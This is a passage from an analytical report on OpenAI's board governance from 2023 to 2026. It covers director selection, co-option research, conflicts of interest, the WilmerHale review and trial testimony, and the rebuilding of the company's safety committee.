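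Employee pressure does not always favour management. In 2025 Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in early 2026. Brockman described the donation as personal, but some OpenAI staff saw it as an attempt by their leaders to stop AI regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

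The dispute peaked in June 2026. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal messages, reports that Kwon, who had accused the board of failing in its duty in 2023, gave employees a preview of a company blog post on 1 June. OpenAI then said publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

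Lovely's headline credits employees, and the Guardrails Alliance cited pressure from inside and outside the company. Brockman's message supports this, since he apologised to staff for the trouble the group had caused them, but he did not say outright that their objections had changed his mind.

This was a much smaller victory than the one in 2023. Brockman kept his post, the first $25 million was already spent or available to spend, and the super PAC had other large donors. In 2023 employees wanted the same outcome as the chief executive, the largest investor and several other investors, and together they could threaten the company's survival. In 2026 employees opposed an executive over a donation that OpenAI did not need. The episode shows that staff can restrain a leader when enough of them object, but not that they would protect a director who tried to dismiss a leader. Employees cannot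 substitute for a board because they have no right to see board papers and no duty to the nonprofit's mission.

### Did Altman bring the change about?

The first of the six questions for telling packing from repair is whether the person being overseen brought about the change. At OpenAI, Altman did, though not alone. He and his allies set the deadline for the board to resign, and he negotiated the terms of his return. His willingness to take the staff to Microsoft made those terms hard to refuse.

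Three directors resigned after Altman, whom they had dismissed, made their departure a condition of keeping the company together. He had the backing of almost the entire staff and of Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power. But OpenAI's executives had demanded the board's resignation on the first evening, when Altman was still considering a new company and friends had to urge him to fight. Employees had financial reasons to back him, and Microsoft was protecting an investment. The directors also won concessions. Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one, which is legally true but doesn't show that the directors chose freely.

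## How OpenAI's replacement directors were chosen

OpenAI called Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo its "initial" board, and *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* (Laird, 2023) reported that as many as six more people might join. OpenAI's directors elect their own successors, so whoever chose these three also influenced who came after them.

### The board from 2023 to 2026

This table counts directors of the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation.

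| Date | Change | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Taylor and Summers join D'Angelo; Microsoft gets a non-voting observer | 3 |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo join; Altman returns | 7 |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, a retired US general, joins | 8 |
| July 2024 | Microsoft gives up its observer seat | 8 |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, joins | 9 |
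| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joins | 10 |
| 2025 | Simo leaves the board and becomes an OpenAI executive | 9 |
| November 2025 | Summers resigns | 8 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run banks, join | 10 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joins | 11 |

During the crisis, Nadella had said that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would play a bigger part in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). An observer would at least give Microsoft advance notice of major board decisions. Microsoft gave up the observer seat after less than eight months, saying that the new board had made good progress. But competition regulators in the United States and Europe were also examining Microsoft's ties to OpenAI at the time.

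Summers resigned after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Neither his departure nor Simo's followed any public dispute with Altman.

### Who proposed names and who objected

The best evidence about the bargaining is a text thread from 21 November 2023. Altman, still out of his job, asked Nadella, Microsoft president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott about possible directors. The thread became evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit, at first with the names blacked out. In May 2026 GeekWire reported many of the names from a newly unredacted copy.

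The Microsoft executives objected to two people. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who once ran Google's cloud business. He had suggested Bing Gordon, a video-game executive, but Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon. Nadella testified that he opposed both because they had ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. That is a normal commercial concern, but the seats were on a charity's board, and Microsoft had no formal role in filling them.

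The executives also suggested many people. Smith proposed two women with experience at Netflix, and Scott went through a long list of technology executives. He also offered, though not seriously, to quit Microsoft for six months and do the job himself. Nadella suggested Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. GeekWire lists 13 people from the thread besides Scott and the three eventual directors. Of those 13, only Desmond-Hellmann later joined the board.

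By evening Altman had proposed the board that later took office, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith called Summers "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers, added "it's bullshit but i want to save this" and asked whether Microsoft could accept it. Nadella asked if he could phone Summers that night.

These messages complicate the New York Times account, in which D'Angelo proposed Summers and Altman liked the idea. Altman may have been complaining about Summers or about the whole deal, but he sounded as if he had made a concession. The outgoing directors had also rejected his request for a board seat, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023).

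Nadella testified, GeekWire reported, that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to ignore them, but Microsoft had just offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff, so its views carried more weight than ordinary advice. Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over the nonprofit's board. The thread is weaker evidence that Microsoft had a veto, since Summers joined despite Smith's opposition.

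One of the six questions for distinguishing board packing from repair is who chose the replacements. Altman and the outgoing board both had to agree to the first three directors, who would oversee Altman, and Microsoft also had a say.

Less is known about how OpenAI chose the three directors it added in March 2024. Its announcement did not say who had proposed them. Altman rejoined the board the day they were announced, just after OpenAI finished a review of his dismissal and less than four months after the old directors had refused him a seat. thezvi counted him as "one very solid vote for Sam Altman" and asked who the new directors were. As a director, Altman could also vote on future directors unless he recused himself.

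### What research says about chief executives and their boards

In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) found that companies appointed fewer independent outside directors when the chief executive was involved in the selection. These companies also appointed more "gray" directors, who do not work for the company but have a conflict of interest. Shivdasani and Yermack counted a chief executive as involved if that person sat on the board's nominating committee or if the company had no such committee.

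Share prices also reacted less favourably to the appointment of an independent director when the chief executive was involved in the selection. Investors apparently expected these directors to be less useful, even though they met the usual tests of independence.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, tried to measure this weakness directly. They reasoned that directors who join under a chief executive are more likely to feel loyal to that person, who probably had a hand in their appointment. Their measure is the co-option share:

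co-option share = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

Coles and colleagues calculated the share of directors who joined a board after its chief executive took office. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010, with about 18,000 observations that each covered one company in one year. The average share was 47 per cent, although 69 per cent of directors counted as independent.

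They then compared the share with what boards did. The average share was 47 per cent, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies varied, was 32 percentage points. A company one standard deviation above the average therefore had a share of 79 per cent.

- **Dismissal.** Chief executives are normally more likely to lose their jobs after their company's shares do badly. The increase weakened this link by almost two-thirds, and when the entire board was co-opted the link nearly disappeared.
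- **Pay.** The chief executive's pay was about 7 per cent higher, or roughly $345,000 a year. The extra pay did not seem to compensate for greater risk, because the executive's wealth was no more closely tied to the share price.
- **Investment.** Spending on buildings, equipment and other physical assets was about 3 per cent higher. This result is less secure, since it lost statistical significance when Coles and colleagues compared companies within industries instead of following each company over time.

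For the dismissal finding, Coles and colleagues counted any chief executive who left before age 60 as dismissed, because companies often describe a firing as a resignation. This is a rough assumption, since some of those chief executives must have left by choice.

The overall proportion of independent directors explained little about chief executives' dismissals or pay. Boards with more independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office responded more strongly to poor performance and paid the chief executive less. Independent directors who joined later behaved, on average, much as if they were not independent.

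These patterns do not prove that co-option causes weak oversight, because a powerful chief executive might win both friendly directors and higher pay. To test this, Coles and colleagues used a rule change that began in 2002, when American stock exchanges moved to require that most of a listed company's directors be independent. The rule was intended to strengthen boards, but companies that fell short added new directors, which raised their co-option share for reasons that had little to do with the chief executive's power. The results mostly held in this test.

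Later research has found both harms and benefits. Miah (2025) links co-opted directors to higher executive pay and worse financial performance, but finds that good governance in other respects reduces the damage. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links them to more innovation, because managers who are less worried about losing their jobs can take more risks. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* reviews evidence on both sides. The innovation result is less reassuring for OpenAI than it would be for most shareholders, because OpenAI's nonprofit directors are also supposed to stop innovations that are too dangerous.

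### OpenAI's co-option share

Altman became chief executive in 2019. Of the six directors in office just before the crisis, only Helen Toner joined after that, in 2021. The board's co-option share, the proportion of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, was 17 per cent, far below the average in the study. Three of the four directors who voted against him had been on the board before he took the job.

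The next table counts directors who joined from the November 2023 settlement onwards. It does not count Altman as a new director in 2024, because he had been on the board since 2015.

| Date | Joined since the crisis | All directors | Co-option share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2023 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| March 2024 | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| September 2026 | 9 | 11 | 82% |

Counting from 2019 gives the same figures. Altman and D'Angelo, who joined in 2018, are the only directors left from the old board, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*.

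The length of Altman's tenure does not explain OpenAI's high share. A long tenure can raise the share, because directors retire and others replace them, but by September 2026 Altman had been chief executive for about seven and a half years, slightly less than the study's average of 8.1 years. His board's share was still 35 percentage points above the average.

Coles and colleagues also calculated a version that gives more weight to longer-serving directors, since influence tends to grow with time. OpenAI's weighted share in late 2026 was roughly 45 per cent, compared with an average of 31 per cent. This is lower than its unweighted share because Altman and D'Angelo have served far longer than anyone else. But the formula counts Altman's years on the board as evidence against co-option, which makes little sense when the concern is his influence over the board.

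The strongest warning is about independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office. They made up about a third of the average board in the study and a third of OpenAI's board just before the crisis. By September 2026, only D'Angelo remained, and he made up 9 per cent of the board.

None of these figures shows that a particular director is loyal to Altman. The share is based on when directors joined, not who wanted them there. It counts Summers as co-opted even though D'Angelo proposed him and Altman seems to have accepted him reluctantly. It also rose slightly, from 80 to 82 per cent, when Christiano joined, which made the board look more captured. Yet that appointment was meant to strengthen oversight, and OpenAI had to appoint another nonprofit-only director under its agreement with California's attorney general.

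The starting date is also debatable. Coles and colleagues expect directors who hire a chief executive to supervise that person more closely. If Altman's term restarted when he was rehired in November 2023, Taylor could count as one of the directors who hired him, and the share in September 2026 would be 73 per cent. That is still high, but the figure depends considerably on whether Altman's return is treated as a continuation of his old job.

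OpenAI also differs from the companies in the study, most of which answered to shareholders. The study measured oversight partly by whether boards dismissed chief executives after poor share returns. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors may need to act when the business is doing very well. The research is a reason to look closely at the directors' independence, but it is not enough to predict how they would vote.

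### Directors' business ties

Some directors also have financial interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. Documents from Musk's lawsuit revealed several of these interests in 2026. In October, campaigners who oppose OpenAI's new structure compiled them in *OpenAI Report Card*, which describes a pattern of self-dealing.

In the largest transaction, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the AI chipmaker Cerebras about two months after signing the California memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all personally owned shares in Cerebras. A contract that size could make their shares more valuable even if OpenAI overpaid.

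Altman also has a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion power developer that has been in talks to sell electricity to OpenAI. The campaigners say he has more than $2 billion invested in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A committee of the US House of Representatives has opened an investigation. Ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

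Taylor has a different kind of tie to OpenAI because he runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of its "Frontier Partners". He also chairs the board that judges Altman's performance, so Sierra could benefit from good relations with the executives he supervises, although the partnership may be worth little and many technology companies work with OpenAI.

OpenAI lists both men as independent in its account of its structure. It also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, two years before the trial. Such policies usually require directors to disclose an interest and stay out of the decision. That would have been practical for Cerebras, because the board of OpenAI Group, the business, had seven voting members by December 2025, and five could still have voted without Altman and D'Angelo.

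Owning the shares does not prove that anyone misused a vote. The most useful evidence would be minutes showing who negotiated the Cerebras contract, who left the room and whether anyone compared its price with other offers, because without them outsiders have to trust that the policy was followed.

D'Angelo's stake in Cerebras also matters because he is the only independent director who was on the board before Altman became chief executive. According to the research, such directors are the most likely to act as a check. If the stake made him a "gray" director, OpenAI would have none left. His vote to dismiss Altman in 2023 is strong evidence that he can oppose him, but it came before this contract.

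### Experience and concern about AI risk

The new directors knew much more about running large organisations than the people they replaced. Taylor had chaired Twitter and been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Desmond-Hellmann had been a director of Facebook and Procter & Gamble and was on Pfizer's board, according to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024). Seligman had been Sony's general counsel and chaired the committee that nominates directors at a space company.

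That experience addressed a weakness of the old board, which had failed to manage either its own vacancies or the aftermath of the dismissal. Experienced directors might have reached the same decision and carried it out better. Taylor said he wanted a "qualified and diverse board" and governance suited to the importance of OpenAI's mission, according to Robison (2023).

The two bank chiefs added in July 2026 fit the same pattern. Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers, and Vince runs BNY, one of America's oldest banks. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Taylor said their experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses and people. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) presents the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, perhaps in 2027. Vince was previously chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs,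 so he is used to telling profitable colleagues that they are taking too much risk. Financial risk differs, however, from the danger of an AI system that people cannot control.

The board lost directors who were concerned about AI safety. Toner worked on AI policy and security, and Sutskever co-led an OpenAI team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. Tasha McCauley testified in 2026 that doubts about the nonprofit's oversight of the business had been growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to Piedmont Exedra.

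Their departure does not show that Altman's supporters wanted to remove people who worried about AI. Toner wrote that the directors had not acted from "a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". But the people who helped find replacements seem to have given AI risk little weight. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella said that he did not think safety was the problem, and that he wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

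He was right about what had nearly destroyed the company, but OpenAI's directors also have to judge whether its products are safe, and they rely largely on its executives for information. A director who understands AI risk can notice omissions in a reassuring answer that other directors may have to accept. No director had AI safety as a main field of work until Kolter arrived in August 2024, more than eight months after the settlement.

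Safety specialists have since returned, but they vote on only one of OpenAI's two boards. Kolter and Christiano are directors of the Foundation but only observers on OpenAI Group's board. They have some power over the business because the Foundation can replace Group directors at any time. However, the other nine Foundation directors vote on both boards, and none of them has made AI safety a career. Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to join them to form a majority on the Foundation's board.

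## How the dispute was investigated afterwards

OpenAI's new directors had to find out whether their predecessors had been right to dismiss Altman. The answer affected their own standing. Replacing the old board looked justified if it had acted without good reason, but if Altman had misled it, the new directors owed their seats to a settlement that let him avoid the consequences.

The explanation a company accepts for the dispute affects what it tries to fix. A board that blames a clash of personalities may look for directors who get on with the chief executive, while one that concludes the chief executive withheld information has reason to demand better access to information or a different chief executive.

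### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors made an investigation a condition of leaving, according to the journalist Ronan Farrow in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. D'Angelo, the only other director, had voted to dismiss Altman, so leaving him off the committee kept a party to the dispute from judging it.

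WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. It examined the complaints that had reached the old board, as well as problems it found itself. The firm briefed the committee several times, and OpenAI announced the results in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It concluded that the dismissal did not stem from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or business partners. It criticised the directors for acting in haste and for not warning important partners, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen the upheaval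 that followed.

WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That standard is easy for a chief executive to meet, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring it. The finding is therefore compatible with the old board having made a reasonable decision.

A larger gap in OpenAI's summary is that it contains no finding on whether the old directors were right about Altman's honesty. They had announced that he was not consistently candid with them. WilmerHale found that the announcement accurately recounted their decision and reasons, which means they had told the public what they really believed.

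The committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. That decision was part of the settlement that had brought Taylor and Summers onto the board. OpenAI also announced new governance guidelines, an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and a board committee on mission and strategy. The hotline could give directors information that does not pass through the chief executive. OpenAI did not say whether the guidelines covered what executives must tell the board.

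### No written report

OpenAI published only a press release about WilmerHale's review, which Ronan Farrow put at about 800 words. Farrow told The Verge in April 2026 that he and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for the New Yorker, had confirmed that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings. Tech Brew, summarising their article, also reported that the review had produced no written report. Court records are consistent with this. Before his lawsuit went to trial, Musk asked the judge to exclude five exhibits about the review, and none was a report by the firm.

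When Farrow asked who had heard the briefings, Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board later had received one. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow that this was a lie. Farrow concluded that it was untrue but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. If Farrow is right, some directors have supervised Altman without hearing the evidence about his dismissal. Since Summers resigned, Taylor has been the only member of the special committee still on the board.

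There are good reasons to avoid a written report. Many witnesses still worked for Altman and may have spoken more freely if nobody was going to publish their words. Opponents in a lawsuit can also try to obtain the report. But OpenAI could have published a version without names, and companies have disclosed far more in other cases. Farrow pointed to WilmerHale's investigations of the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which led to hundreds of published pages.

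The lack of a report could matter more if OpenAI sells shares to the public. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets shareholders demand certain company records, and Farrow suggested that they might use it to request the material behind the review. They would have to rely on minutes, notes and whatever else the participants kept.

The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it understood OpenAI's new board had created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest, including his. OpenAI had not disclosed the details.

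The review also had little influence in court. Musk wanted to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury, arguing in part that OpenAI had selectively claimed legal privilege, the rule that lets a client keep its lawyers' work secret. If a company publishes its lawyers' favourable conclusions but withholds the evidence, those conclusions can be hard to challenge.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers granted part of Musk's request in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). OpenAI's witnesses could tell jurors that the company had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent law firm had investigated independently and that OpenAI had relied on its work. She reasoned that such testimony would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She did not find the review biased.

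### What witnesses said under oath

Musk's lawsuit brought out evidence that the review had not made public. In July 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). That October, Gonzalez Rogers upheld an order for Sutskever to produce a memo about Brockman that the old board had read before it fired Altman (MLex, 2025). After a trial in April and May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU, so its verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board.

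Sutskever gave some of the most detailed evidence in a deposition in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He described a 52-page memo that he had written for the three outside directors at their request. He opened it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to shut the discussions down.

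Sutskever thought dismissing Altman was the right response and had considered it for at least a year. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures of 2023 produced one. At the trial he added that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

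Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he had not checked several of her claims with the people they concerned, which was a serious weakness in his evidence. For example, the memo repeated a story that the start-up investor Y Combinator, Altman's previous employer, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had attributed the story to Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked him about it. Sutskever suggested in the memo other people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He now regards secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

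He did not withdraw his criticism, however, even though he had reasons to go easy on Altman. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

Murati's testimony supported the core of the memo. She said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, had at times deceived her and had undermined her as chief technology officer, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Yet she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she also testified that he still put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear after his return.

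So much of Sutskever's case against Altman came from Murati that their accounts are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be. Toner and McCauley had their own experience of what Altman told the board.

Toner testified that no single event had caused Altman's dismissal, and that the directors had seen a "pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*). She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. By then she was used to hearing little from the company, and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee it.

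Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT was released, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony alone would be weak evidence, but on this point it matches Toner's.

McCauley said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She listed three groups of concerns: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* adds that McCauley described Altman's claim that she wanted Toner off the board, and the directors' worry that he was not disclosing possible conflicts of interest. Sutskever admitted that he, like Altman, had at one point backed Toner's removal.

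Altman rejected the accusation of dishonesty. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", but acknowledged that people he had done business with had called him a liar, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He testified that the directors had told him he was not consistently candid and had refused to explain further. Lopatto and Field (2026), in their live coverage of the trial, reported that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board. He also said he had never received money from OpenAI's start-up fund and took no part in its dealings with companies in which he had an interest.

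Altman had been more forthcoming with Farrow. He attributed his reputation to a wish to please people and avoid conflict, and said this had caused problems, especially earlier in his career. That explanation fits Murati's complaint that he told different people different things, but not the board's learning about ChatGPT from social media.

### Where the accounts agree and clash

Nearly everyone criticised how the old board handled the dismissal. WilmerHale found that the board had not made a full inquiry. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. Murati said it was neither transparent nor trustworthy, and Altman said he had warned the directors that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos. This testimony supports WilmerHale's main criticism.

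WilmerHale and the directors who dismissed Altman agreed that trust had broken down, but not on why. WilmerHale described a failed relationship without saying who was at fault. Three of the four directors testified that Altman's conduct was the cause, and the executive who replaced him for two days gave testimony that partly agreed. This evidence is strong enough that OpenAI's summary should have addressed it directly. It is weaker as proof of any particular lie, because the directors never tested the allegations and any conclusions WilmerHale reached about them remain private.

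The accounts differ most on safety. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another senior executive, thought about a safety review of a model called GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify about nonprofits, to assume that a chief executive had released a model without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept such a chief executive, even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one.

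WilmerHale may have been right that no dangerous product prompted Altman's dismissal, but its finding is incomplete. Directors who could not believe what he told them could not judge whether OpenAI's technology was safe, even if they had no complaint about any particular model.

The summary also omitted an episode that reflects badly on the old board. Sutskever testified that within days of the dismissal, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. Employees and investors might reasonably have wanted to know that the board had considered letting a competitor lead the company.

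### How independent the committee was

Delaware's courts have a test for whether a committee of directors can fairly judge its colleagues. The state's Supreme Court set it out in *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), for cases in which shareholders sue directors on a company's behalf. The board can appoint a special committee to investigate, and the committee may ask the court to dismiss the suit. The company must then prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions. It must also give the court a thorough written record of the investigation. Even if the company passes this test, the judge may let the suit continue.

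Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the test strictly in *In re Oracle* (2003). Shareholders had accused Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and other directors of selling shares on inside information. Two Stanford professors, who had joined the board after the sales, investigated the claims. Their report of more than 1,000 pages recommended dropping the case. The court refused because the company had not shown that the professors could be impartial. One of the accused also taught at Stanford, and others had links to the university as donors. The court did not accuse the professors of acting in bad faith.

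These rules govern lawsuits and did not bind OpenAI's review, which concerned the choice of a chief executive. They are still useful for judging it, because OpenAI's committee resembled Oracle's in having two well-regarded members, Taylor and Summers, neither of whom had been a director during the events they examined. Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman, knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he said he was too removed to assess the investigation itself.

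A Delaware judge would probably have objected to both men overseeing the inquiry, because they owed their seats partly to Altman's agreement, and a finding that he deserved dismissal would have reopened that settlement. Any new director would have had the same difficulty, but OpenAI could have avoided it by asking a retired judge with no seat on the board to oversee the inquiry. The Delaware judge would probably also have objected that there was no written record, which *Zapata* requires.

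OpenAI only partly meets the third test for distinguishing board repair from board packing, which is an independent inquiry with published findings. A reputable law firm gathered the evidence, but it reported to directors with a stake in the outcome, and the company published conclusions without the supporting evidence.

### A published inquiry at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, handled a scandal more openly. Its employees had opened accounts customers had not asked for, and in September 2016 its board began an investigation. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) sets out the findings of a committee of four directors, assisted by the law firm Shearman & Sterling.

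| | Wells Fargo | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Four directors, including the chair and vice-chair | Two directors who joined after the dismissal |
| Length of inquiry | About seven months | Three months |
| Documents | Searched more than 35 million | Reviewed more than 30,000 |
| Interviews | 100 | "Dozens" |
| Published findings | 110 pages | A press release of about 800 words |
| Result for executives | The board took back another $75 million in pay from two former leaders | The board endorsed Altman and Brockman |

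Wells Fargo had to examine practices across a national bank, while OpenAI's dispute involved a small group of people, so the difference in scale does not mean that WilmerHale was less thorough. The difference in publication matters more, because Wells Fargo's shareholders could read why the board held particular executives responsible. Wells Fargo (2017) announced the pay it was recovering from those executives on the same day.

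Wells Fargo published the report of its inquiry, but the inquiry was not independent. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a commentary published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called such reports nominally independent but "in-house". The directors released theirs two weeks before shareholders voted on their seats. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, had recommended voting against all four members of the committee that ran the inquiry. According to American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look*, the report did not disclose that Shearman & Sterling, the law firm that assisted the inquiry, was also defending the bank's directors in a shareholder lawsuit over the same scandal.

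Taylor and Summers had a better claim to independence than Wells Fargo's investigators, because nobody could accuse them of causing the problems they investigated. But critics could compare Wells Fargo's 110-page report with other evidence, and executives blamed in it could challenge it in detail. Toner, McCauley and Altman have no comparable document to dispute.

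## How OpenAI's safety committee was rebuilt

WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the old board had not dismissed Altman over product safety. In May, OpenAI faced a dispute that was openly about safety. The board created a Safety and Security Committee that month with Altman as a member, then rebuilt it without him in September.

### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever led the Superalignment safety research team with Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time" and accused it of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*).

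The team was a research group, so closing it did not remove a formal check on releases. But OpenAI lost two senior people who were willing to disagree with its executives, one of whom had voted to dismiss Altman.

The board announced its new committee on 28 May, within weeks of the departures. OpenAI (2024) said that it had begun training its next frontier model and welcomed "a robust debate at this important moment". It did not connect the committee to the departures, though the timing suggests that they also influenced the decision.

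### Two committees in four months

| | May 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor, who also chaired the board | Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor |
| Other directors | Altman, D'Angelo and Seligman, with Nakasone from June | D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman |
| Staff members | Five senior technical staff | None |
| Mandate | Review safety processes within 90 days and advise on critical safety and security decisions | Oversee safety processes and major model releases |
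| Power | Make recommendations | Delay a release until OpenAI deals with safety concerns |
| Reporting line | Full nonprofit board | Full nonprofit board, which shares oversight of releases |
| What came before | The end of the Superalignment team and the start of training on a new model | The 90-day review and criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety |

Six of the May committee's nine original members worked for OpenAI. They were Altman, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. OpenAI did not say whether the staff members could vote.

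This membership made some sense for a 90-day review, which needed people who knew how the company tested its models, but it was a poor design for permanent oversight. The staff were assessing processes they ran themselves, and Altman could help write advice about his own company's decisions and then vote on it as a director.

OpenAI published the committee's recommendations on 16 September, after the full board reviewed them. The first was to establish independent governance for safety and security. Altman, Taylor and the five staff members left the committee, while D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. Kolter, who had joined the board a month earlier, was the only new member.

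OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) presents the committee's restructuring as a result of the planned review. Morris thought Altman was removed from the committee to address concerns about conflicts of interest. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* gives the same reason and also cites criticism over the Superalignment team. These explanations are compatible, since the review began amid such criticism and the reviewers could hardly have ignored it.

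The redesign moved away from packing, because Altman gave up his seat on the committee that oversees him and the committee gained power. He remained a director, however, so he still had a vote on the board the committee reports to. The committee also lost expertise when the OpenAI staff on it left. Kolter was then its only AI researcher, although Nakasone knew a great deal about cybersecurity.

OpenAI said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with the authority to delay a release. It did not say whether the committee could order a delay alone. The board had nine directors at the time, so if a delay needed a board majority, the four committee members would have been one vote short. The California memorandum later gave the committee itself explicit power to halt a release.

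The committee and the board also reviewed the safety assessment of OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI did not say whether they asked for changes, or whether they finished the review before the model's release.

### How OpenAI decides to release a model

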